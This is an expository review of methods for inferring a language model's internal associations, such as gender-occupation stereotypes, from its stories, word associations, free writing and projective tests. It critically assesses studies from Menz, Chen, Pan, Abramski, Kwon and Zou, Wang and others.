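# Using a Language Model's Own Text as Evidence of What It Associates Internally

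## What is inferred from a model's text, and what could make the inference wrong

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Researchers who want to know what a model associates with a group of people, a concept or itself often start with its writing. They ask for stories, word associations or reasons for an answer, and from these they infer latent associations. A latent association is a link between two concepts in the model's weights or activations, whether or not it shows in a given output. The weights are the fixed numbers set during training. The activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights each time it processes text.

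Studies of social bias often infer a model's internal associations from the text it writes. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in AI-written animal stories, notes that auditors often use short stories as test cases even when fiction is not their main concern. But the model's training, the wording of the request and the software that picks each word can each produce a pattern in the stories that looks like an association.

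### From prompt to text

A model works on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Each token becomes a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "nurse" after "the night-shift" ends up with different numbers from "nurse" after "determined to". The list that represents a token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

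The text that comes out is a generation. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a particular generation $y$ of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability that a story has a woman in it is the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over every possible story that has one. Nobody can compute that sum, so researchers sample a batch of stories and count how many include a woman. Under the formula, early choices also constrain later ones. Once a character is named "Emma", "she" and "her" follow for the rest of the page, so a story of a thousand words may contain only one choice about gender.

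A base model is trained only to predict text, and it continues any text in whatever way its training text makes likely. Chatbots also go through post-training, which makes a base model follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, describes the usual two stages. Developers first train the model on example instructions paired with good responses. Then people rank alternative responses, and developers train the model further to produce the kind ranked higher (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

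This second round of training, RLHF, makes it harder to infer a model's associations from its output. Lin gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Mao Zedong was". A model tuned for neutrality will probably complete it with facts. Without RLHF, a model trained only on English text would probably continue more negatively, and one trained only on simplified Chinese text might continue more positively. The tuned model's completion reflects a decision by the developers at least as much as what people have written about Mao.

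### Three senses of "associates"

"The model associates nurses with women" can be a claim about probability. It then means that the model gives B (women) a high probability once A (nurses) is in the context, $P(B \mid A, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. However, the model might give B a high probability whatever A is. If its stories about plumbers also nearly always feature women, a high value for nurses does not show an association specific to nurses. Testing for one requires a comparison with $P(B \mid A', c)$, where $A'$ is another occupation.

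It can also be a claim about closeness. Hidden states are lists of numbers, so they have directions, and two concepts are close if their vectors point in a similar direction. The common measure is the cosine,

$$\cos(h_A, h_B) = \frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\lVert h_A \rVert \, \lVert h_B \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The claim that a model associates A with B can also be causal, meaning that representing A makes the model more likely to produce B. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's activations. The researcher strengthens or removes the representation of A, changes as little else as possible, and measures how much the probability of B changes.

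Millière sorts experiments on models along much the same lines, into behavioural studies of what a model outputs, probing studies that try to decode information from its activations, and interventional studies that manipulate those activations. The three kinds of study can give different answers for several reasons.

Two words that never occur together can still have very similar vectors if they affect the meaning of passages in similar ways. Millière makes this point about latent semantic analysis, an early method of turning words into vectors. "Doctor" and "physician" are a plausible case, since a writer who has just used one has little reason to use the other next. High probability does not require similar vectors. Adding "the nurse's name is John" to a prompt makes "he" almost certain without changing the model's weights.

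A model's activations can also encode information that doesn't affect its output. An internal probe is a simple classifier or other readout used to detect what hidden states encode. Millière cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed particular linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. Information that a probe could read with high accuracy did not always matter much to the output. Likewise, a probe might find "female" in the hidden state for "nurse" even though the pronoun in the story depends on something else.

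Auditors worry more about the reverse case, in which a model has an association that its text doesn't show. Post-training could even out the pronouns a model writes after "nurse" without removing an internal link to gender that an intervention would still expose. *Neutrality Bites* cites a study by Gillespie in which leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided gendering the subject of an ambiguous story. Gillespie suspected that the developers had done this deliberately. Such stories are poor evidence that a model has no internal gender associations.

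### One hundred stories about a nurse

Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot the prompt "Write a short story about a nurse" 100 times, each time in a fresh session, and the nurse is a woman in 97 of the stories. Sampling error is small, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 92% to 99%. But the interval applies only to repetitions of the same prompt at the same settings, and it doesn't explain why the rate is so high.

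At least five explanations are available, and they differ in what they predict when the researcher changes something.

| Reading | Where the 97 comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Most nurses in the training text are women | The base model gives a similar figure, and occupations rank as they do in the text |
| Genre convention | Fiction about nurses features women more than other writing does | The figure drops if the prompt asks for a duty roster or an incident report |
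| Post-training default | Later training made women more common as lead characters | The same model before post-training gives a lower figure; afterwards women also lead stories about plumbers and pilots |
| Sampling setting | The model gives women a moderate lead, and the way the software draws tokens exaggerates it | The figure moves when the setting changes and the prompt does not |
| Internal link | Representing "nurse" itself raises the probability of a woman | The figure survives new wording, genres and settings, and falls after an intervention that weakens the link |

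These readings overlap. A genre convention is a regularity in one part of the training text, and any regularity that reaches the output has to pass through the weights, so there is always something internal in a weak sense. The last reading is worth stating separately only if it claims that the same link also affects the model's output in tasks that have little in common with storytelling.

Real data on nurses resemble the invented case. For *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) used 100 differently worded prompts to collect 500 nurse stories from each of four chatbots available in the winter of 2023–24. Between 98% and 100% of the nurses were "she", whereas 88% of nurses in US Census data are women. Women were also overrepresented among doctors (50% to 84%, compared with 39% in the census) and surgeons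 (36% to 80%, compared with 18%). The excess of women in all three professions suggests that part of the nurse figure is unrelated to nursing.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found the surplus across a much wider range of occupations. They had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations and inferred each main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5. They suspected that post-training was the cause, and for comparison they ran GPT-2 XL, which was built before post-training was heavily used. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. This fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL is also much older than the other models and learned from different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Isolating it would require comparing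 a base model with its own post-trained version.

Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most female to most male. For all ten models, the ranking agreed better with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than with the actual make-up of the US workforce. On Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.46 and 0.74 against the ratings and between 0.34 and 0.66 against the labour data. So something raised the number of women in nearly every job but left the stereotyped order of the jobs largely in place. A single count such as 97 reflects both effects. For nurses, there is some reason to think that the link with women existed before the general increase. Menz and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 made about 85% of nurses women, although the largest version of GPT-2 wrote mostly about men overall.

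Menz and colleagues found that adding adjectives to their prompts drastically changed the share of women among doctors and surgeons, but not among nurses. When the prompt included "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic", fewer than 12% of doctors and surgeons were women in every model, while nurses were at least 92% women whatever the adjective. Yet the same paper cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5-turbo made only 58% of nurses women, whereas Menz and colleagues got 100% from a model of that name. The versions may have differed, and the earlier prompts were less varied. The small effect of adjectives on the nurse figure suggests that it isn't an accident of phrasing, but every one of these requests was for a very short story at default settings, so genre, post-training and sampling remain possible explanations.

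Researchers rarely vary the sampling settings. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) analyzes 23,400 texts from six models. Five of the models used the same temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn, and the same top-p, which cuts off the least likely tokens. The sixth used its own defaults. To check stability, the study repeated the sampling at a fixed setting, which shows how much the results vary by chance but not how much they depend on the setting.

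### Does the count measure the link?

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The classic method for checking it comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit" because a score reflects both the trait being tested and the procedure used, and one score alone is not enough to separate the two. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix.

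The matrix can provide convergent and discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures that should not agree. Two methods should agree more when they measure the same trait than when they measure different traits. Ideally, one method's measure of honesty should also correlate more with another method's measure of honesty than with its own measure of courtesy.

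One of their examples of failure is a word-association test. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on traits such as courtesy and honesty and also took an association test meant to measure the same traits. For the four most successful traits, the two measures of the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16, while peer ratings of different traits correlated with one another at .63 to .78. The ratings mostly reflected whatever made classmates rate a child well or badly in general, and the association test measured very little.

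For a language model, the "traits" are links such as nurse–woman and pilot–man, and the methods are stories, forced choices (tasks in which the model must pick from a list the experimenter supplies) and internal probes. Evidence would be convergent if every method ranked occupations in a similar order. It would be discriminant if the story count for nurses correlated more strongly with other measures of the nurse link than with the story count for plumbers. The general surplus of women that Chen and colleagues found is method variance of the kind Campbell and Fiske warned about, because it comes from the storytelling, regardless of the job. The methods may also fail to converge. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories, cites a 2025 comparison that found no significant correlation between standard bias metrics and metrics based on long, realistic tasks such as bedtime stories.

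Lin also worries that a psychological test may not work on a model, because the test relies on some background mechanism that people have and the model may lack. A test validated on people therefore needs to be validated again on models.

### Cues about the purpose of the test

The model might also produce the 97 women in response to the nurse prompt, or fail to, because of what the request suggests about the researcher's aims. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described how strongly this can affect people. When an experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they tended to answer "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically answered "Where?" Other volunteers received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and instructions to keep working. The experimenter gave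 up after five and a half hours, while the volunteers were still working. Orne called this work highly informal, and each group had three or four people. He inferred that volunteers try to be "good subjects" by working out what the study is for and helping it succeed.

Orne called the cues that convey the hypothesis "demand characteristics". Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, distinguish these cues from demand effects, the changes in results that the cues can cause. The direction of a demand effect is hard to predict. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the hypothesis without being obvious, and that a subject who sees exactly what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in the opposite direction.

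A prompt that resembles a published bias test could shift a model's output in either direction, because post-training favours responses people like and the training text may well include such tests. Chen and colleagues chose open-ended stories partly for this reason. They argued that sentences with ambiguous pronouns may reveal the purpose of a test, whereas a request for a story opening conceals it. That was a reasonable hope in 2025, but it weakens as stories become a standard audit tool. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do respond to such cues.

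### What happened when psychologists tried this on people

Inferring hidden associations from free responses is an old idea. Psychologists use projective tests to infer traits from the story or meaning that a person gives to ambiguous material. In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), for instance, people tell stories about pictures of unclear social situations. The rationale is that the stories will reflect their experiences and needs, including needs they would not or could not report if asked. The argument for the nurse prompt is nearly the same, with a model in place of the person telling the story.

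Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, reviewed the evidence on inkblots, the TAT and drawings of human figures. They found support for a small number of scoring indexes and none for the substantial majority. They also found that published studies reported markedly larger effects than unpublished ones. They warned that researchers usually validate a test on two groups of similar size, one with the condition and one without, which makes the test look better than it will in a clinic where the condition is rare.

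Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, objected that this was a slanted reading. They pointed to four decades of research in which achievement, power and intimacy motives, scored from TAT stories, were associated with business success, holding office and warm relationships. In reply, Lilienfeld and colleagues cited a meta-analysis in which story-based achievement scores had small positive correlations with real-world achievement, averaging .19 and .22. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because the review had already listed the achievement measure among the few that met its standards. It rejected the impressionistic reading of stories that most practitioners used. It also assessed what each index was valid for, rather than calling projective tests valid or invalid as a class. A count of pronouns in a hundred stories written by a model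 can be assessed in the same way.

Asking a model about its associations is more direct than inferring them from its stories, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives reasons, from studies of people, to doubt such answers. In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean–moon", and then did a word-association task with cues such as naming a detergent, for which the target answer was "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. In another study, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one.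 Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, and that they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Part of their evidence was that outsiders gave the same explanations. Students who read an emotional passage from a novel said that a description of a messy crib had increased its impact. The description had made no detectable difference, but students who read the passage without it also predicted that it would increase the impact.

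Critics have disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion ever since. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that the data do not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the problem Orne had raised. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that readers of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a fair target for introspection. Newer data also give more support to self-report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several respects and then say how they had chosen. They compared the reports with a computational model of each person's choices. For this kind of decision, people were often right, and more accurate than informed observers. Evidence of privileged access has to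 show this advantage over observers, because privileged access means that a subject has information about itself that an outsider could not get from the same inputs and outputs.

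## The case for reading associations from free text

In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the memorised word pairs influenced the students' associations but were missing from their explanations. The best reason to read a model's free text is that a link between two concepts can likewise affect what the model writes, even if the model couldn't describe that link when asked.

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can collect its text, even if the developer keeps the weights private, as with many commercial models. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) points out that many older bias tests measure a model's internal vectors, which outsiders often cannot get from modern models. Text is also what users read, so if a model keeps writing anxious women and calm men, they encounter that stereotype whatever the weights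 contain. Finally, stories can reveal associations that nobody thought to include in a test made of prepared items.

Abramski and colleagues treat a model's answers to careful prompts as a proxy for its internal representations. This works only if researchers can rule out wording and genre as explanations for the answers.

### Finding associations that nobody listed

Most bias tests begin with a pair such as "old man" and "forgetful" and check whether a model links the two. Pan, Raj and Zhu (*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, 2026) instead collect a model's stories about people from different groups, then search for any description that appears more often for one group than for another. They applied this framework to three small open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen3-8B.

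The models wrote each story from a prompt template that specified a person, such as John, a particular place and a limit of ten sentences. The 87 places fell into ten categories, including healthcare, sports and law. The people differed in gender, race or religion, and in the main version of the task each story included two of them. This produced 29,580 stories for each model and each wording of the prompt.

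The analysis has three stages. In the first, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, lists the defining traits of each character and checks the list against the story. It then splits compound descriptions into single traits. A separate program merges traits that mean nearly the same thing, such as "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter".

The second stage keeps the traits whose frequency depends on the group. For a trait $Y$ and a group $A$, within one category of places, the framework computes a distinctiveness score:

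$$S(Y,A) = \frac{n_A(Y) - \min_i n_{B_i}(Y)}{N_A}$$

Here $n_A(Y)$ is the number of characters from group $A$ who have the trait, $N_A$ is the total number of characters in that group, and the subtracted term is the lowest count among the other groups. Negative scores become zero. A trait counts as associated with $A$ if its score is positive and a chi-squared test of independence between trait and group gives a p-value below 0.05.

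In the third stage, Qwen3-32B discards traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women. Pan and colleagues checked the automated steps by hand on small samples. In 50 stories, the extraction step found 99% of the traits it should have found, and 93% of the traits it listed were correct. The filter for definitional traits was right in 98 of 100 cases.

The framework's main strength is that it compares groups. A count of women in nurse stories reflects both the model's association of nurses with women and a general surplus of women in its stories. Subtracting one group's result from another's cancels out any habit that raises a trait equally for every group, such as a tendency to write helpful characters.

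However, when there are more than two groups, the formula can give a trait a positive score for every group except the one with the lowest count, because it subtracts the lowest rival count. Suppose "nostalgic" describes 60 of 100 White characters, 55 of 100 Asian characters, 50 of 100 Black characters and 10 of 100 Middle Eastern characters. The scores are 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0, and the chi-squared test is significant. The framework would report nostalgia as an association of three groups, when the only striking fact is how rare it is in the fourth. Something like this may have happened in the real results. In stories set in places of art and leisure, "nostalgic" is among the three strongest racial associations for both White and Asian characters. Subtracting the highest rival count would solve the problem.

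The significance threshold is also loose. At 0.05, about one in twenty traits with no link to any group will pass the test, and the framework tests every trait in every category of places without correcting for the number of tests. Some of the several hundred associations it reports for each group are therefore probably due to chance.

The stronger associations include things a prepared list might have missed. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote about one character at a time, "determined" was distinctive of women in law and economics. When it wrote about two at a time, "nervous" was distinctive of women in law, and "supports a friend" of men in healthcare. Pan and colleagues also highlight "entrepreneur" for Black characters and "medical professional" for Asian characters as going beyond the usual stereotypes. The "medical professional" association is familiar, but "entrepreneur" would be an unusual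 item on a bias test.

The associations a researcher finds depend on the wording of the prompt. Stories with two characters were so uniformly friendly that Pan and colleagues added two more prompts, one inviting both good and bad events and one asking for difficulties. The number of associations for women rose from 277 with the original prompt to 423 with the first addition and 524 with the second. For men, it rose from 167 to 251 and 329. The prompt asking for difficulties didn't produce the most associations for every group, although Pan and colleagues say it consistently did. The count fell from 684 to 674 for Asian characters and from 755 to 735 for Buddhists.

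The content changed more than the counts. Under the negative prompt, "struggles to communicate" became much more common for Asian characters. The request for difficulties explains why a character struggles, but not why the model gave this particular struggle to the Asian character, and that pairing is the better evidence of an association.

Pan and colleagues also copied the hidden states that represent the characters in one prompt into a second prompt, which asked for a story about a string of placeholder letters. For gender and race, this yielded more associations than the ordinary prompt did. For religion it yielded fewer, 1,156 instead of 2,987, and "devout" for Christians dominated the strongest ones. The same model therefore gives different inventories depending on how the characters get into the prompt, and neither inventory is obviously complete.

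### Collecting word associations

Free association gives genre fewer opportunities to interfere than a story does. In this task, the model receives a cue word and can respond with any words. A large collection of these responses, with the frequency of each response to each cue, is called a set of word-association norms.

Abramski and colleagues used one set of word associations from people and three from language models. For the human set, Small World of Words, people saw a cue and gave the first three words that came to mind. Researchers repeated this 100 times for each of about 12,000 cues, collecting roughly three million responses. For the model sets, together called LLM World of Words, researchers gave Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku the same cues, 100 times each. They cleaned the human and model data in the same way, for instance by correcting spelling and reducing words to their base forms.

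Abramski and colleagues then turned the norms into a network. If "cat" comes up 20 times in answer to "dog", the link between the two words has a weight of 20. They dropped links that occurred only once and words that do not appear in WordNet, a large database of English.

To measure how strongly "woman" connects to "doctor", researchers place some activation on "woman" and let it spread. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links. The measure is the activation on "doctor" after a fixed number of steps. It includes indirect routes, so activation could reach "doctor" from "woman" through "nurse" and "hospital" even if nobody answered "woman" with "doctor". The researchers then repeat the process from "man" and compare the two results.

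To measure gender stereotypes, Abramski and colleagues use five pairs of starting words, such as "mother" and "father". The targets are 25 adjectives stereotyped as female, such as "compassionate", and 25 stereotyped as male, such as "forceful". This gives 125 paired differences for each set of adjectives, and the bias score is the effect size across them.

The main advantage of this method is that people and models did the same task, so a researcher can test whether a model's stereotype is stronger than the human one. Counting pronouns in stories doesn't allow that comparison. Researchers can also reuse the norms, since any word in the network can serve as a target.

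Abramski and colleagues support the method with earlier research on how quickly people recognise a word after seeing a related one. Activation in networks built from either models' or people's answers correlates with people's reaction times. This shows that the models' answers have a human-like structure. It is weaker evidence about what a model holds internally, because it compares the answers with human behaviour. A direct check would compare them with the model's hidden states.

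Sampling one model 100 times also differs from asking 100 people. People's answers vary because their lives and vocabularies vary, whereas a model's answers to an identical prompt vary only because the software draws tokens at random. In the finished networks, a word has an average of 26 links in the human data, 28 for Llama 3 and only 8 for Haiku. Haiku may have fewer associations, or it may just repeat the same few answers.

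### Writing with no topic given

Both methods so far supply a subject, either a person or a cue word. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tried to remove it. They wrote 36 short prompts in six styles that name no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." Some prompts are only punctuation. Sixteen open models from four families each generated 16,000 continuations, for 256,000 samples in total. One of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled each sample by topic.

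The families had clear favourites:

| Family | What stood out |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1% of samples) and mathematics (24.6%) |
| Llama | Literature (9.1%), with a good deal of psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%) |
| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%, against 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and under 0.05% for GPT-OSS) |
| Qwen | Multiple-choice exam questions |

The models' text differed in difficulty as well as topic. A separate model graded 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming samples as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's. These patterns are fairly robust. Kwon and Zou randomly split the prompts into halves and got similar results from each. They also had two other models relabel a subsample, and all three labellers classified more than half of GPT-OSS's output as mathematics or programming.

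Some discoveries were things no prepared test would include. About 7% of samples degenerated into a repeated phrase, and one of Llama's phrases contained working links to someone's personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

But Kwon and Zou obtained all of this by leaving out the chat template, the text that chat software puts around a user's message to mark who is speaking and often to give standing instructions. When they put it back, the models often stopped writing freely and replied with questions about what the user wanted. A typical reply to "Let's think step by step" was a question about what the user would like to think through.

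The same narrowing occurs when the task has a topic. Kwon and Zou had 14 models each write 50 metaphors about time. With the template, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

This makes it hard to claim all the advantages of free text at once. Text written with the template resembles ordinary use but shows a small part of what the model can write. Removing the template makes the text far more varied, but ordinary users never meet the model in that setting. It also doesn't undo post-training. More than a quarter of the repetitive samples from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained courtesies such as "let me know" and "feel free to", which look like leftovers from training as an assistant.

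The prompts weren't entirely neutral. Mathematics and programming were the most common topics after conversational openings and bare punctuation, while openings such as "This article presents," led more often to medicine and biology. An opening that names no topic can still suggest a genre, which makes that genre's usual topics more likely.

Kwon and Zou also warn against treating the topics a model writes about most as its strengths. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its samples, the lowest share of any family, but they note that it doesn't necessarily score worse than the others on tests of legal knowledge. Their evidence comes from an existing benchmark rather than a new test, and it covers only one subject. The reasoning is still sound, because a legal question itself makes legal text likely, so a model that rarely brings up law unprompted may still answer the question well.

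The study gives the model no cue word, so it measures how probable a topic is in general, not how strongly the model associates that topic with another concept. That makes it a useful baseline for testing whether GPT-OSS connects some group with programming in particular.

### From free essays to choices

If a model's favourite topics are more than an accident of the writing task, they should also show up in other tasks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Revealed Preferences* with twenty models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 20 essays from a prompt that began "Write about anything you want." Llama 3.3 70B, itself one of the twenty, labelled the essays. The most common tone was "contemplative" (336 of the 400 essays), followed by "whimsical" (19). The most frequent theme was memory (38), followed by attention (28).

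The researchers then gave an essay to Llama 3.3 70B and asked for a casual question, of the kind people post on Quora, that might prompt an answer like it. An essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special. They mixed 20 of these questions, which they called "leisure" questions, with 180 real Quora questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and factual lookup.

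Each model then saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories. From each pair, it named the question it would prefer to answer, then answered it. The researchers corrected for any tendency to favour a question because of its position in the pair, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, which corresponds to choosing the top category in 97% of direct comparisons between the two.

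This may be convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense, or it may be the same habit measured twice. Writing an essay and choosing between two questions are different tasks, and the questions were short and deliberately rough, so they did not look like prompts for a meditation. If the contemplative tone belonged only to the essay genre, there would be no obvious reason for it to influence which question a model picks.

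However, the two measures are less independent than they look. The leisure questions exist because a model judged that they would lead to text like the free essays. Both tasks also ask the model to do as it likes, either by writing on any topic or by choosing the question it would "prefer". If post-training has taught models to sound thoughtful whenever someone asks what they want, that training could produce both results. The study includes no base models, so it cannot rule this out.

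Another, simpler flaw in the comparison is that a language model wrote all 20 leisure questions, while people wrote the other 180. Models may favour text written by models, whatever its subject. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues could test this by having Llama write questions from ordinary answers about troubleshooting or relationships and checking whether those also beat the human-written ones.

Another possible explanation is that questions about memory or fungi are safe. In a further analysis, the models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome, which lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points. They also avoided questions with a high risk of harm. Questions about memory or fungi are unlikely to have either problem. They also resemble requests to explain a concept, which were the next most popular category.

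The result supports the view that current models generally lean towards reflective subjects when they can choose between questions. It cannot show that a model prefers questions built from its own essays to those built from another model's, which would be the discriminant evidence, because all twenty models chose from the same pool of leisure questions.

Even that tendency depends on the setting. GPT-OSS-120B was in both this study and Kwon and Zou's, where its model family produced mostly programming and mathematics when run without a chat template. In this study, the twenty models seldom wrote anything informational when asked for an essay on any topic. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also gave each model "free time" with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as Mandelbrot sets, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A model has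 no single default behavior when left alone, because every such setup involves some prompt and some set of tools.

### Picture stories

Projective tests take the inference from text to hidden traits further than any other method, and researchers have given several of them to models. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) showed seven of the original TAT pictures to 15 models that can process images. For each picture, each model wrote three stories under each of three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 63 stories per model.

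Four models scored the stories on an established clinical scale with eight dimensions, each running from 1 (least healthy) to 7 (healthiest). On 90 stories that human experts had already scored, the models' scores differed from the experts' by about 0.6 points on average, and their rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.60 to 0.68.

The subject models scored highest on understanding why people act as they do, portraying complex characters and having a coherent sense of identity, with averages of 6.23 to 6.36. They scored lowest on self-esteem, moral commitment and handling aggression, with averages of 4.92 to 5.54. Dzega and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression, which is a strong description of scores that are all above the scale's midpoint.

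Dzega and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker scores. Post-training may make the models less likely to write hostile or morally troubling stories, perhaps particularly when they identify the prompt as a psychological test. Alternatively, the models may be less able to represent such material. They acknowledge that the study has no condition that would distinguish between these explanations.

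It is also unclear whether the scale measures anything like personality in a model. Newer and larger models mostly scored higher, with GPT-5 at 6.7 and Llama 3.2 90B at 5.1. Two of the models' highest-scoring dimensions correlate with intelligence test scores in people. Because the scale rewards coherent plots and rounded characters, it may only measure how well a model writes. The four models that did the scoring were also subjects. Only two of them ranked near the top, so there is no clear sign of favouritism, but independent scorers would have been better.

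Finally, the pictures are famous, so a model could recognise them and draw on decades of published commentary about what people see in them. When researchers developing a second projective test showed Gemini one of the original TAT cards, it identified the TAT, gave the card number and supplied the usual interpretations.

### GenPT

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed that second test in *GenPT*, using new material to avoid this problem. They used image generators to produce 28 ambiguous scenes and 13 inkblots, which psychologists and artists reviewed, and added 97 unfinished sentences. They also gave the models personas, so that the results could be checked against known answers. For personality, the personas were 15 anime characters whose traits fans had rated on a website. For mental health, they were 15 profiles of people seeking counselling, each with a level of depression risk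 and suicide risk from 0 to 3.

GenPT has three stages. First, the model plays a persona and responds to eight scenes, ten inkblots and twenty sentence openings. Next, an "interpreter" model turns the responses into scores on clinical scales. Then a "diagnostician" uses the scores to estimate the persona's personality or level of risk. The researchers ran the last two stages with three small models in turn and compared the results with the persona's answers to standard questionnaires.

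The paper's main argument for GenPT is that it resists social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The paper repeats the tests with the persona in a job interview, under instructions to show its best self, and in a confidential counselling session, under instructions to be honest. On the suicide questionnaire, 71% of the answers that changed in the job interview moved towards lower risk. In the counselling session, 88% of the changed answers did, although that setting is supposed to encourage people to disclose distress. GenPT's three versions showed no consistent movement towards healthier results.

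A test can achieve this by being stable, or by being so noisy that no bias could show. GenPT's agreement statistics suggest noise. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of ratings, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the two risk measures, the questionnaires had kappas of 0.67 to 0.79 between the neutral setting and the two framings. Of GenPT's twelve kappas, across three models, two measures and two framings, ten were negative and the highest was 0.05. A persona's GenPT risk level in the neutral setting was essentially no help in predicting its level under either framing.

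Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to the small sample, since each persona contributes only one label per measure. A small sample makes kappa imprecise, but the twelve values should then scatter around the true agreement rather than all fall near or below zero. At least one version also showed drift. With Intern-S1-mini as interpreter and diagnostician, 82% of the changes in depression risk under the job-interview framing were towards better health. Since there were only 15 personas, that must be nine changes out of eleven.

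The accuracy results have the same problem of scale. With four risk levels, uniform guessing would be right 25% of the time, or 3.75 times in 15 on average.

| Method | Depression level correct | Suicide level correct | Kappa under job framing (depression; suicide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.13 (2 of 15) | 0.20 (3 of 15) | 0.77; 0.67 |
| GenPT with Qwen3-8B | 0.20 (3 of 15) | 0.40 (6 of 15) | −0.17; −0.11 |
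| GenPT with Phi-4-mini | 0.40 (6 of 15) | 0.27 (4 of 15) | −0.07; 0.01 |
| GenPT with Intern-S1-mini | 0.40 (6 of 15) | 0.07 (1 of 15) | −0.20; −0.42 |

Overall, GenPT was right in 26 of 90 cases (29%). It did better than the questionnaires in most comparisons, but the questionnaires did worse than guessing. The questionnaires did better on personality. On average, GenPT got between 1.2 and 2.2 of the four letters of a Myers-Briggs type wrong, compared with 0.73 for the questionnaire and two for coin tosses.

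One result does favour GenPT. After a long supportive counselling conversation, depression ratings from GenPT with Qwen3-8B shifted by 0.80 of a level on average, while those from the questionnaire shifted by 0.08. A measure of someone's current state should respond to such a conversation. But GenPT's ratings shifted by only 0.07 and zero with the other two models, so the larger shift was due more to Qwen3-8B than to the inkblots and pictures.

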